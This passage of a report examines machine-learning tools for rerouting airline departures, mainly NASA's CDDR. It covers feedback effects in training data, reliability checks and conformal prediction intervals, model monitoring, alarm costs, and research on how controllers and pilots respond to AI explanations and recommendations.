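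Zelinski and colleagues acknowledge that they could not validate the projection without records from other areas. NASA has since reported 3,870 candidates in Houston for fiscal year 2025, more than a third of the total the learned model predicted for all ten areas. Only Charlotte was less busy than Houston. Unless NASA changed how it counts candidates, the models probably predicted far too few for Houston. The year was different and NASA had updated the software, so a proper test would apply the models to Houston's weather and traffic in the same months.

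### When recommendations become training data

A reroute also changes the records that developers will use to train the next model. When a model's own predictions change the data in this way, researchers call it performative drift. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts a patient is likely to return to hospital, which leads doctors to take preventive action. If this works, the patient stays well, and the records link the same symptoms to a better outcome.

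A queue for a departure fix can produce the same effect. Suppose ten flights plan to use the eastern fix, and each adds four minutes to the wait, so the next flight would wait 40 minutes. The tool recommends that five of them be rerouted south. They are, and the next flight waits 20 minutes.

If developers record the original plans and the final wait, their data will pair ten planned flights with a wait of 20 minutes. A second model trained on many such days would predict 20 minutes for ten planned flights, even though the wait was that short only because the first model's recommendations led to reroutes. The predicted saving from going south might then be smaller than the RTC, so the tool would recommend no reroutes and the wait would return to 40 minutes.

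CDDR is partly protected against this. Its learned models predict only the runway and how long a flight would taxi without traffic, while the scheduler uses rules to calculate the queue from the flights' current plans. Air traffic control also approved only 59 of its reroutes at Dallas in a year, too few to have much effect on the training data. A nationwide system such as SMART could change much more traffic. A model that predicts delays directly from past records would also be more vulnerable to this problem.

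The tool could also create feedback by hiding flights from airlines. Youlton and colleagues suggest using their request predictor in live operations to help assess candidates. If the airline's screen had shown only the flights that the random forest predicted the airline would request, it would have hidden about 35 of the 44 that airlines requested in the test period. The records would then have listed those flights as "not requested", and the next model would have learned to hide similar ones.

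A model like Evans and Lee's, which predicts whether traffic managers will accept a route, could narrow the choices they are given. If the tool offers only routes with high scores, traffic managers can accept only those, and their decisions will seem to confirm the scores. Good routes with low scores would never be tried, so nobody would learn that the scores were wrong.

To limit these effects, developers can record each flight's original plan, what the tool recommended, whether anyone saw the recommendation and which route the flight took. If nobody saw a recommendation, they should treat its outcome as unknown instead of counting it as a refusal. They could also show staff a small random sample of low-scoring reroutes, chosen only from routes the airline has already listed. This would take staff some time, but it would show whether the tool was filtering out reroutes they would have wanted.

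## How can the tool tell when its predictions should not be used?

Developers can use four kinds of check to find unreliable predictions:

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or stale inputs | A data feed that has stopped | Recent data that are wrong |
| Unfamiliar inputs | A storm worse than any in the training data | Familiar inputs that now lead to different delays |
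| Prediction interval | A take-off time too uncertain to act on | A change since developers set the interval's width |
| Recent errors | A lasting loss of accuracy | A disruption that ends before its errors show up |

The first three work before anyone sees a recommendation. Tracking recent errors requires waiting until flights have taken off.

### Missing and stale inputs

The simplest check is to set an age limit for the data in each feed. If aircraft positions normally arrive every few seconds, a two-minute gap is probably a fault. The limit is harder to set for traffic restrictions, because an hour without updates could mean either that the feed has failed or that nothing has changed. A regular "still connected" message from the sender would let the tool distinguish between the two.

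When NASA's runway model falls back on its default answer, the taxi and landing models use that default as if it were a prediction, so a take-off time based on it can look ordinary. The software should pass a warning along with the default, all the way to the airline's screen.

Wrong inputs are more common than missing ones. In the Dallas/Fort Worth snapshot from Coupe and colleagues, 27 of 96 runway predictions used at least one wrong input. The software returned a default or replaced an obviously wrong answer in only three cases. Some of the wrong inputs were predictions, such as the departure fix a flight would use, so no check could have found the mistake at the time.

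### Inputs unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution detection means checking whether a new case resembles the training data. A range check is enough for the 70-knot wind in the earlier example, because no training flight had a wind that strong. Unusual combinations of values are harder to detect. Suppose an airport usually handles 45 departures an hour with two runways or 20 with one. If a runway closes while 45 flights are still due, the training data includes both 45 departures and a single open runway, but never in the same case.

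One solution is to measure the distance from the new case to the most similar past case. If the standard deviations are 12 departures and 0.5 runways, that distance is two standard deviations. Developers could measure the same distance for 999 ordinary flights kept out of training and set the alarm threshold at the 990th smallest distance. About 1% of ordinary flights would then trigger the alarm.

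*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a 2026 paper on using cameras to help land aircraft, cites several detection methods of this kind, including one based on nearest neighbours. Coupe and colleagues describe no such check for CDDR. NASA does store charts of the input values with some of its trained models, according to Coupe's slides, and those charts would be a starting point for building one.

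An input's distance from the training data is an imperfect guide to prediction error. A new aircraft type may look unfamiliar but taxi like the others, so predictions for it may still be accurate. During a staffing shortage that the model has no data on, the inputs look normal but the predictions may be wrong.

### Prediction intervals

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the real outcome a stated share of the time. *Prediction of airport on-time performance* (2026) describes one way to produce a 90% interval, which is to train a model to estimate the 5th and 95th percentiles of a flight's delay. But the training does not ensure that the delays of 90% of new flights will fall between those estimates.

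Split conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use as their starting point, sets the width from errors the model has already made. For take-off times it works as follows:

1. Train the model on one set of past flights.
2. Use it to predict take-off times for 999 other past flights.
3. Calculate the absolute error for each, so that ten minutes early and ten minutes late both count as 10.
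4. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
5. Find the rank k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where N is the number of errors, ε is the acceptable share of misses and the brackets mean rounding up. Here k = 1000 × 0.9 = 900.
6. Read off the 900th smallest error, say 14 minutes, and use it as the interval's half-width.

If the tool predicts that the Miami flight will take off at 15:08, the interval runs from 14:54 to 15:22.

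The method requires the old and new errors to be exchangeable, which means that every order of the 1,000 errors is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so the chance that it is no larger than the 900th smallest old error is 900 in 1,000. This holds for any model, however the errors are distributed, but a poor model will have a wide interval.

The 90% coverage is an average over all flights. If one flight in ten leaves in a storm, the intervals could cover only 50% of those flights and 94.4% of the others, and coverage would still average 90%. Developers can let the width vary by starting from predicted percentiles instead of a single predicted time. They then measure how far each past outcome fell outside its predicted range (or inside, as a negative number) and move both ends of new ranges outward by the 900th smallest value, or inward if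 that value is negative.

CDDR selects reroutes with large predicted savings, so the 999 past errors should come from earlier reroute candidates. Dallas produced only about that many candidates in a year.

The interval is also for a take-off time, but the airline needs to know the saving, and nobody can observe past errors in predicted savings. Developers could combine the 95% intervals for the two routes into an interval for the saving with at least 90% coverage. But if the errors are normally distributed and a 90% interval is ±14 minutes, a 95% interval is about ±16.7 minutes. The Miami flight's predicted saving of 17 minutes would then range from −16 to 50 minutes, which is too wide to help anyone decide.

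### A storm that doubles the errors

The guarantee fails when new flights differ from the 999 old ones. In a normal distribution, 90% of errors lie within 1.645 standard deviations of zero, so a half-width of 14 minutes implies a standard deviation of 14 / 1.645, or 8.5 minutes. If a storm doubles this to 17 minutes, the interval reaches only 0.82 standard deviations on each side:

Coverage = 2Φ(14 / 17.0) − 1 ≈ 59%

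The screen would still show a 90% interval, but about four flights in ten would fall outside it. The interval would need a half-width of 28 minutes to cover 90% of flights again.

Using more old flights does not fix this. With 99,999 errors from the same calm period, the tool would estimate the width more precisely, but the width would still be wrong.

### Intervals that adapt

Gibbs and Candès adjust the interval after each outcome. The tool keeps a working miss rate, a, which starts at the target of 0.1 and determines which old error sets the width. A smaller a gives a wider interval. After each flight the tool updates it:

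new a = old a + γ(0.1 − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ sets how fast a changes. With the paper's value of 0.005 for γ, a miss lowers a by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. One miss therefore cancels out nine hits, and the width settles where the outcomes of one flight in ten fall outside the interval.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock prices. During the 2008 financial crisis, a fixed interval failed to cover the swings in shares of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive interval's coverage stayed close to its target.

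They also proved that the long-run miss rate reaches the target however the data change. With these settings, the observed rate over T flights differs from 10% by at most 181/T. After 10,000 flights this limit is 1.8 percentage points, but after 100 flights it is more than 100 percentage points, so it does not constrain the observed rate.

In the storm example, the method would need roughly 37 outcomes to raise coverage from 59% to 67%, and about 100 to reach 85%. At 40 departures an hour, 100 outcomes take two and a half hours. With a larger γ, the method would react faster, but the width would fluctuate more in calm weather.

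#### The wait for outcomes

These figures assume the tool learns each outcome before it makes the next prediction. Airlines at Dallas typically request a reroute 20 minutes before pushback, and the aircraft may then taxi for another 20 minutes or more. At 40 departures an hour, about 27 other flights leave in those 40 minutes.

El Halabi and Brandt (2026) simulated this problem in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*. In one experiment, they doubled the spread of the errors. Coverage, averaged over the last 100 predictions, fell below 89% and stayed there for 136 predictions when each outcome arrived before the next prediction, and for 223 when it arrived 40 predictions late. At 40 flights an hour, 223 predictions take more than five and a half hours, and the storm may be over by then. The tool would then show intervals that are too wide for the calmer weather.

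Averaging over 100 predictions makes recovery look somewhat slower than it is. But El Halabi and Brandt chose the best speed for each delay using the simulated results, which a live tool could not do.

Keeping the last 100 errors instead of 250 shortened the dip in 24 of the 28 cases where the errors all moved in one direction. It lengthened the dip in 27 of the 35 cases where the errors became more scattered, probably because the chosen speed was also lower. A tool therefore needs different settings for a closed runway that delays every flight and a storm that makes delays erratic.

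Late feedback can still be useful if the disturbance lasts long enough. El Halabi and Brandt divide the feedback delay by the time it takes for the correlation between errors to fall to about 37%. If outcomes arrive after 40 minutes and the correlation takes an hour to fall that far, the ratio is 0.67 and about half of the correlation remains. If the correlation takes 20 minutes to fall that far, the ratio is 2 and 14% remains. In their simplest simulations of correlated errors, adapting stopped helping at a ratio of about 1.

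A rerouting tool can detect some wrong predictions before the flight takes off. If the Miami flight is still on the ground at 15:23, the tool can already record the predicted interval as wrong. If it waited for take-off instead, its first results after a storm begins would come from flights that left quickly, which would make the predictions look better than they are.

### NASA's monitoring

NASA monitors its learned models on two timescales. The real-time monitor checks predictions from the last few hours against what happened and compares their accuracy with the model's accuracy in offline tests. It scores predictions made from correct inputs separately from those made from wrong inputs, which helps engineers tell whether a fault lies in the runway model or in something that supplies its inputs.

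The long-term monitor uses nightly summaries to show how accuracy drifts over months and how the learned models compare with other methods. NASA also records the code version, settings and test results for each trained model, so engineers can reproduce an earlier version if a new one performs worse.

The Dallas/Fort Worth snapshot shows how hard it is to interpret a few hours of data. The runway model was right for 80 of 93 flights (86%), excluding three default or replaced answers, compared with 93.2% over the whole 2022 season. If errors were independent, a result that bad would occur by chance about once in 100 batches of this size. The airport had about 900 departures a day, enough for nearly ten such batches, so an alarm set at that level would go off about every ten days even if nothing had changed. But errors cluster because flights in the same hour share the same weather and runways,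 so false alarms would be more frequent.

Nightly summaries average out much of this noise, but they hide short failures. If accuracy fell to 60% for 100 flights during one storm, the two-week average would drop by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

Both monitors mainly serve engineers. Coupe and colleagues describe no rule that withdraws recommendations from the airline's screen when accuracy falls.

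### Intervals in aviation studies

*Probabilistic Forecasting of Inbound Demand Using Conformal Prediction* (Simons, 2026), a master's thesis, is the closest test of these methods in traffic management. Using about two years of data from Dutch air traffic control, Simons added percentile predictions to the existing forecast of arriving traffic, then corrected them with the adaptive method. The intervals stayed closer to their 90% target over time than intervals with a fixed correction, and were slightly narrower on average.

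The study also compared the learned intervals with a simpler statistical error margin. Each was scored by adding the interval's width to a penalty for misses, so a lower score is better. With a 90% target, each unit by which an outcome falls outside the interval adds as much to the score as 20 units of width. The learned intervals scored 25.1% lower than the simpler margin.

Simons then examined alarms that warn 150 minutes ahead that traffic will exceed capacity. A traditional alarm goes off when a single traffic forecast is above capacity. A probabilistic alarm goes off when the chance of exceeding capacity passes a chosen threshold. At some thresholds, the probabilistic alarm produced fewer false alarms and fewer missed alarms than the traditional one. Simons identified these thresholds using past data, so the improvement in live use may be smaller.

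*Probabilistic Multi-Agent Aircraft Landing Time Prediction* (Kim, Yoon and Lee, 2025) describes a neural network trained on 2023 arrivals at Incheon, near Seoul. The network uses nearby traffic to help predict a landing time and a standard deviation for each aircraft. Its landing times were more accurate than those of three simpler types of model. The training penalizes both large errors and needlessly large standard deviations. But the standard deviation is also learned from data, so it too can be wrong in unfamiliar conditions. The test data were the last tenth of the year's records, so the results give little evidence of how well the network predicts landings during summer storms.

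*Handling Weather Uncertainty in Air Traffic Prediction Through an Inverse Approach* (Lancia, Falanga and colleagues, 2025) predicts aircraft positions up to an hour ahead in the busy upper airspace controlled from Maastricht. It uses about five million examples from January and May 2024, with satellite rainfall maps and wind data. Its network outputs the parameters of a probability distribution over positions, and the prediction is the most likely point. The paper calls its method an inverse approach because it tries to work back from observed conditions, such as bad weather, to the route changes behind a flight's movement.

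Their design can combine several bell curves, which would suit an aircraft that might pass on either side of a storm, but they used a single curve because it gave the lowest average error. If half the flights went 40 miles north of a storm and half went 40 miles south, the most likely point on a single curve would be in the middle of the storm.

Lancia and colleagues report an average percentage error below 2%, and for latitude an hour ahead only 0.01%, or about 0.3 nautical miles. Surprisingly, overall accuracy was no worse at 60 minutes than at one or two. The data contain each flight's position every minute, so the results would look too good if minutes from the same flight were in both the training and test data. The wind data also came from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that a live tool would not have. The team did not report how often aircraft stayed within the predicted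 range, which an alarm would depend on.

Studies often don't test whether their uncertainty estimates are reliable. *Probabilistic prediction of estimated time of arrival* (2024) criticizes earlier studies that produced uncertainty estimates but judged them mainly by the average error of a single predicted value. That error is the same whether the uncertainty intervals are far too narrow or far too wide.

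### What to do when an alarm goes off

The tool can widen its prediction interval, withhold the recommendation or revert to an older method. A missing input may affect only one flight, while a fall in recent accuracy affects every flight at the airport.

Widening the interval is the mildest response, and it changes the list of recommendations only if the tool uses the interval to choose them. CDDR does not, so the Miami flight would stay on the list even if the standard deviation of its saving doubled from 10 to 20 minutes. The chance that the reroute would fail to save time would then rise from 4.5% to 20%. A rule that withholds any reroute with more than a 10% chance of failing to save time would take the flight off the list.

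Dispatchers can also use a wider interval when planning fuel. If the upper end of the interval for a flight's taxi time rises from 37 minutes to 51, the dispatcher may want to add fuel for 14 more minutes on the ground.

*Integrated Prediction and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Air Traffic Management* applies similar caution to plans that hold flights on the ground before departure. Its model predicts a range of possible capacities for 30 US airports. The planner then chooses delays that work reasonably well even if the true probabilities differ from the predicted ones by up to a set amount. When the researchers artificially reduced airport capacities, this method performed up to 15.6% better than one that relied on the predicted probabilities. But allowing for larger differences can cause unnecessary delays when the forecast is right.

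It makes most sense for the tool to withhold a recommendation when an essential input is missing or conditions are far outside its training data. The flight then keeps its filed route, and staff can still arrange a change by telephone. But if the tool withholds all recommendations in severe storms, staff lose its help when they are busiest, so they need to know that it has stopped making them.

Reverting to an older method helps only if that method is still accurate. In the 2022 parallel run at Dallas, the two systems' accuracy on departure runways rose and fell together, as did the spread of their errors in landing times. This is unsurprising because they shared data feeds and a scheduler. Keeping the hand-built model as a backup would also require the maintenance that NASA wanted to avoid. A simpler backup, such as the median taxi time for each runway over the last hour, would be easier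 to maintain, but developers would have to test it on bad days first.

The rules also need to be stable, or recommendations for a flight close to a limit could keep appearing and disappearing. For example, the tool could stop making recommendations when recent coverage falls below 80% and resume only when it rises above 88%. If the crew has already accepted a reroute, the tool should warn the dispatcher rather than automatically reverse it, because another late change carries its own risks.

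### The cost of false and missed alarms

A false alarm hides a good reroute and usually delays the flight by a few minutes. If the tool fails to flag a bad reroute, the flight can spend longer in the air, burn more fuel and, in rare cases, be exposed to a hazard that the reroute helped create.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidate reroutes are bad, that a bad reroute loses 24 minutes and that a good one saves eight. An alarm that catches 80% of the bad reroutes saves 40 × 24 = 960 minutes. If it also goes off for 10% of the 950 good ones, it loses 95 × 8 = 760 minutes, for a net gain of 200, and 95 of its 135 alarms are false. If it goes off for more than about 13% of the good ones, the airline loses more time than it gains by using the alarm.

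With these costs, the tool should withhold a reroute when the chance that it is bad exceeds:

8 / (8 + 24) = 25%

That calculation works for delays, but not for safety conditions such as whether a flight has enough fuel for its new route. For those, the tool needs a fixed rule that no predicted saving can override.

Developers can also set an alarm by first choosing the share of bad cases they are willing to miss. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) does this for test flights, using the ranking formula above. For reroutes, developers would need past examples of bad ones, each with a risk score. To miss at most 5%, they would need at least 19 examples, since ⌈20 × 0.95⌉ = 19. With exactly 19, the alarm would have to go off at the lowest score among them, which could produce many false alarms. NASA has not published such examples for CDDR, and collecting them is slow because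 the tool reroutes only about four flights a month.

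## How can controllers and airline staff know when to trust a recommendation?

Automatic checks can withhold some bad recommendations, but people have to catch the rest, often within minutes and while handling other flights. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting a tool's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers have mostly tried to help by adding explanations to the advice. These sometimes raise controllers' trust a little, but studies so far have not shown that they improve controllers' decisions.

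### One reroute, three decisions

The dispatcher has to decide whether the new route suits this particular flight, given its fuel, its passengers' connections and the weather along the way. Munro and Mogford found that dispatchers at three US airlines plan fuel alongside other tasks, which often interrupt the planning. Dispatchers also have to recalculate the fuel whenever the route, the payload or the alternate airport changes, so even a good reroute adds work and another opportunity for error.

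The traffic manager has to decide whether the change helps the flow, which depends on how much room there is at the new fix and in the sectors beyond it. The controller who gives the clearance needs a complete route that works and enough time to issue it, but doesn't need to know how many minutes the airline will save.

A NASA photograph of CDDR in use shows runway timelines, a map of the terminal airspace and a table of route options. The table below is an invented example of what each person could see at 14:25 for the Miami flight, 20 minutes before pushback:

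| | Dispatcher | Traffic manager | Controller giving the clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Southern route: take off at 15:08 instead of 15:25, fly nine minutes longer, arrive eight minutes earlier | Move one departure from the eastern fix to the southern one | The full new route, with the changes marked |
| Reason | Six aircraft are ahead in the eastern queue, four minutes apart | Long eastern queue, spare capacity at the southern fix | The airline and the traffic manager agree |
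| Uncertainty | 31% chance of saving more than the RTC of 12 minutes | Chance of overloading the next sector rises from 11% to 23% | The crew needs the route by 14:35 |
| Age of the data | Pushback time: 4 minutes; restrictions: 2 minutes | Restrictions: 2 minutes; sector forecast: 1 minute | Flight plan: 1 minute |
| Not considered | Storms beyond the fix; fuel on board | Controller staffing | Whether the crew has re-entered the departure procedure |

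The 31% figure corrects for the tendency of large predicted savings to be too high, using the assumptions from the earlier example. Without that correction, it would be 69%. A dispatcher might well accept the reroute at 69% but would probably decline it at 31%, so showing an uncorrected probability could be worse than showing none.

The last row lists what each person still has to check. It is the easiest row to produce because developers already know which inputs they left out.

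### Attributions, counterfactuals and displays

CDDR's scheduler is easy to explain because it follows rules, so the tool can list the aircraft ahead in the queue and the spacing between them. The machine-learning models that predict runways and taxi times are harder to explain because each prediction combines the results of many small decision trees.

#### Feature attribution

Feature attribution divides a prediction among the model's inputs. One common method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP adds the inputs in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the prediction.

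Suppose a model predicts a 10-minute wait in an ordinary hour, 18 minutes in a storm, 14 minutes in a rush and 30 minutes when a storm and a rush coincide. Together they add 20 minutes, which SHAP divides as follows:

Storm = ½ [(18 − 10) + (30 − 14)] = 12 minutes

Rush = ½ [(14 − 10) + (30 − 18)] = 8 minutes

A traffic manager might conclude from the attribution that spreading out the departures would save eight minutes. The model predicts that it would save 12, cutting the wait from 30 minutes to 18. The attribution adds up correctly but doesn't show that each problem makes the other worse.

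Other methods have different weaknesses. A breakdown plot, which software such as DALEX can draw, adds the inputs in a single order, and that order can change the result. The storm accounts for eight of the 20 minutes if it is added first, but 16 if it is added second. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's predictions for slightly altered versions of the case. The formula can fit decision trees poorly, because their predictions jump when an input crosses a threshold.

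All of these methods explain the model's output, whether or not the output is right. If CDDR predicts the wrong runway, an attribution can correctly show that that runway made the predicted taxi short, and this may make the wrong prediction more convincing to the dispatcher.

#### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different recommendation. For the Miami flight, the explanation might be that the reroute would not qualify if the spacing at the eastern fix were 15 miles instead of 20. The eastern delay would then fall from 25 minutes to about 19, reducing the saving to about 11 minutes, just below the RTC.

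Traffic managers can use this explanation because they often know whether a restriction is about to ease. But if it did ease, airlines might move other flights back to the eastern fix, and the queue would shrink less than the explanation implies. The eastern example is also only one of many possible counterfactuals. A southern delay of 13 minutes instead of eight would rule out the reroute too, but a dispatcher who sees only the eastern example might not think to check the southern queue.

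#### Visual displays

A map can show routes, storms and queues at a glance, but its colours and lines can mislead. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested a tool that helps pilots choose an airport when they cannot land at their destination. The tool marked slightly wet runways in red, which many pilots found hard to ignore even though they judged the runways safe. One said the red had made him look more closely at a different airport. A thin line on a map can also make a route through changing weather look more certain than the forecast justifies.

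### What controllers made of explanations

Most research on explanations in air traffic work concerns conflict resolution, in which a controller changes the path of one or more aircraft to keep them apart. Flow management usually allows more time. Two European projects, TAPAS and ARTIMATION, covered both kinds of work or something close to it. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain* (Valle, Lema and colleagues) reports the results of TAPAS. *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2022) reports the conflict-resolution part of ARTIMATION. That project's other task was explaining delays, according to CORDIS's *Building trust in air traffic management AI*. For *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (2025), Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues interviewed controllers and reviewed earlier projects,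 including MAHALO.

| Study | Task | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| TAPAS, first trial | Flow management, one day ahead | Spanish operational staff balanced simulated traffic around Madrid over three days |
| TAPAS, second trial | Conflict resolution | Spanish controllers worked two simulated high-altitude sectors over three days |
| ARTIMATION, conflicts | Conflict resolution | Nine controllers compared three displays in a one-hour simulation |
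| ARTIMATION, delays | Predicting take-off delay | Controllers compared SHAP, LIME and DALEX |
| MAHALO | Conflict resolution | Controllers received advice with varying amounts of supporting information |
| Fennedy and colleagues | Conflict resolution | Eight controllers discussed an imagined recommendation |

#### More trust without more understanding

In the ARTIMATION experiment, an optimization program proposed ways to resolve conflicts, and controllers saw its proposals in three formats. The "black box" showed only the solution. The heat map added green and red areas for the safe and unsafe paths the program had explored. The storyboard showed the solution step by step, along with what the controller would need to do if they waited. It sometimes also showed a less efficient alternative.

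Eight of the nine controllers preferred the black box, mainly because it let them decide faster. One said controllers have about a second to understand a proposal. The controllers also objected to the red areas on the heat map, because red on their screens means that immediate action is needed.

The controllers rated their confidence in using the tool slightly higher when it came with explanations. The average was 2.89 out of 5 for the black box, 3.11 for the storyboard and 3.22 for the heat map. Hurter and colleagues concluded that explanations increase trust. But with nine controllers, the gap between the black box and the heat map is only three rating points in total, which three controllers could produce by each giving one point more.

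Explanations did not improve the controllers' sense of why the program had chosen its solution. In the hard scenarios, all three formats scored 3.44 on this measure. If the small rise in confidence was real, it came without better understanding, and controllers could become more likely to accept bad advice. Hurter and colleagues report ratings and interviews, so their results do not show whether anyone made better choices.

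MAHALO also provided little evidence that explanations help. Fennedy and colleagues report that the results depended on how closely the advice matched a controller's own approach, while the amount of supporting information had no main effect.

#### Flow managers wanted to see the impact

The first TAPAS trial is the closest of these studies to a traffic manager's work. The tool looked for sectors with too many flights on the next day's schedule and proposed ground delays or lower altitudes to reduce the load. It had learned by trial and error in simulation, which made its decisions hard to explain. The team therefore trained a separate decision tree to imitate those decisions and used it to produce explanations. These explanations can be wrong wherever the tree's decisions differ from the tool's.

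The participants found the explanations appropriate but sometimes hard to access. The tool also gave details they said they would never use during a shift. They wanted to see what a solution would do to each sector, how much delay it would save and how many flights it would affect. They also wanted to be sure the tool did not favour one airline or country over another.

The tool's design restricted their judgement because they had to accept or reject its solution to many problems as a whole. If a rerouting tool worked the same way, a traffic manager who objected to one reroute would have to accept it or lose several good ones.

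SESAR JU, the European research partnership that funded the project, announced after this trial that the results helped confirm explainability as a key element of trust. After both trials, Valle and colleagues concluded instead that trust came mainly from using a system that worked, and that seeing a solution's impact was more valuable than an explanation. Flow managers already trust a EUROCONTROL program that assigns delays, even though they cannot see how it reaches its answers. Valle and colleagues' conclusion carries more weight because it covers both tasks, but it also relies on questionnaires, observation and discussion.

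In the conflict-resolution trial, controllers wanted to see the aircraft involved, the time left and a single best solution, and to have the option to look for others. They tended to accept solutions they would not have chosen themselves, as long as these resolved the conflict.

ARTIMATION's other task, predicting take-off delay, is even closer to CDDR. Controllers preferred DALEX to SHAP and LIME. But Fennedy and colleagues report that they criticized all three because the explanations did not convey why the chosen inputs mattered operationally. For CDDR, "six aircraft are ahead of you" would probably be more useful than a bar showing each input's influence on the taxi time.

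#### When controllers want an explanation

Fennedy and colleagues asked eight licensed controllers from four countries to imagine a busy sector in which an AI system proposes turning one aircraft and changing another's altitude. The controllers then considered 11 reasons for wanting an explanation:

- All eight wanted one when writing a report, and seven when justifying a decision to a supervisor.
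- Six wanted one to learn from the AI, or to understand why it treated two similar conflicts differently.
- Half wanted one when they disagreed with the AI.
- Only one wanted one when they already agreed with it, and then only on request.

Five controllers also saw no need for an explanation when they doubted the system, partly because they would doubt the explanation too.

These are opinions about an imaginary tool, but they suggest a weakness in explanations shown only on request. People would rarely open one when they agree with the tool, so it would not help if both were making the same mistake. If CDDR does not account for a storm beyond the southern fix and the dispatcher overlooks it too, the dispatcher has no reason to ask for an explanation. Warnings about what the tool ignores should therefore always be visible. Details can appear on request, for example through a "Why?" button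 that highlights the relevant traffic, as one controller suggested.

*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, a 2026 study, reports a more demanding test in which controllers judged two AI agents that issue clearances. The controllers considered whether each agent had identified the relevant aircraft and whether its plan made sense given those aircraft. They often found that the agents fell short of good controlling, and they adjusted their trust accordingly. Showing the relevant aircraft was enough to explain an agent's behaviour, but the controllers still had to judge the plan.

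### The contract to explain CDDR

In September 2024 NASA gave ATAC, a California company, a twelve-month contract to develop explanations for the components of CDDR and demonstrate them. No results appear to be public, and NASA's list of the programme's technical papers, last updated in June 2026, includes none on this work. ATAC's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) SBIR* describes only an earlier project, in which the company applied its method to a NASA model for finding unusual safety incidents.

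The contract's stated purpose was to give researchers access to the explanations. Fennedy and colleagues point out that Europe's aviation regulator distinguishes explanations for designers and auditors from those for users. ATAC's work could help engineers find faults in the runway model but be of little use to a dispatcher with a few minutes to decide.

### Following bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to give a computer's advice more weight than it deserves. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) showed that this bias can affect people who check the advice. In the experiment, 30 airline pilots used a rerouting tool on four simulated flights that needed a new route. Ten pilots sketched their own routes, and the computer calculated the fuel and time. Another ten could also ask the computer for a route that met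 their limits on turbulence and rain. The last ten had both options and also received a suggestion automatically.

In one case, the computer suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms in Texas. It had treated the weather forecast as certain, although the storms could easily grow together. In another case, it suggested passing north of a storm, which was the better choice because of the winds. The two cases had opposite results:

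| Pilots' tool | Chose the poor eastern route | Chose the slower southern route |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Suggestions on request | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Automatic suggestion | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Automatic suggestions therefore helped when they were good and seem to have hurt when they were bad. The southern routes took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. The harm is less certain than the benefit, because chance alone would produce a gap as large as four against one in groups of ten about 15% of the time.

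The pilots who took the bad suggestion had not accepted it blindly. Nine of the ten who received it automatically explored more than one type of route in detail, compared with five of those who only sketched routes. Several considered a western route, rejected it because of moderate turbulence near the end, and then chose the computer's route, which they examined less critically. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

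This suggests that a tool should show the same information for both routes. If CDDR's screen listed the storms on the filed route but not those on the alternative, a careful dispatcher could make the same mistake as those pilots.

*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes a repeat of the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* combines both groups and concludes that an early recommendation can change how people assess the situation. A poor recommendation can strongly influence them to make a poor decision.

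#### Recommendations and the traffic at Hanover

Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect with 32 professional pilots in a simulator. In one scenario, the destination airport closed and the tool recommended Hanover. The tool had no traffic information, but any pilot who asked about traffic would have learned that Hanover was running out of room for more arrivals.

Six of the eight pilots who received recommendations chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with one of the eight who had no AI support. That difference is statistically significant, but it may overstate how much the recommendation narrowed the pilots' thinking, since two of the pilots without AI avoided Hanover because Berlin was closer. Five of the eight pilots without AI mentioned Hanover's traffic, compared with two of the eight who received recommendations. Chance would produce a gap this large about 16% of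 the time.

Another version of the tool gave no recommendation but showed possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight. Four of eight pilots using it chose Hanover without considering traffic. When the tool also gave recommendations in an emergency, three of eight did. Pilots using that combined version decided fastest in two emergencies, probably because they had already formed a plan that the recommendation could confirm.

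CDDR could do the same by showing dispatchers the queues, restrictions and storms before it recommends a reroute. Thirty of the 32 pilots said the tool's greatest benefit was having all the information in one place.

Zhang and colleagues also reviewed research from other fields, where explanations often led people, including experts, to rely too much on a tool. Showing the model's confidence worked better, provided it was well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Making people decide before they saw the advice also reduced over-reliance, but users disliked it. A dispatcher with 20 flights to plan could not decide first for every recommendation, though the method would suit training.

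### Refusing good advice

There is less evidence on the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice. In the 1994 experiment, all ten pilots who automatically received the good northern suggestion went north. There are more refusals in real operations, but it is usually unclear which were mistakes.

Alaska Airlines tested Flyways, a route-planning tool from the company that later built SMART, for six months from mid-2020. Dispatchers accepted 32% of its suggestions, according to Kwon in *Aerospace America*. One reason for the refusals, according to Fortune (2021), was that the software might propose flying towards a storm it predicted would clear before the aircraft arrived, and dispatchers were not always comfortable relying on that prediction.

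They may have been right to refuse even if the storm usually cleared. If a good reroute saves eight minutes and a bad one loses 24, as assumed earlier, a 30% chance that the storm persists is enough to make declining the better choice.

If the dispatcher declines the recommendation and the storm then clears, the records will make the refusal look like a mistake, even though it was the better decision given what the dispatcher knew.

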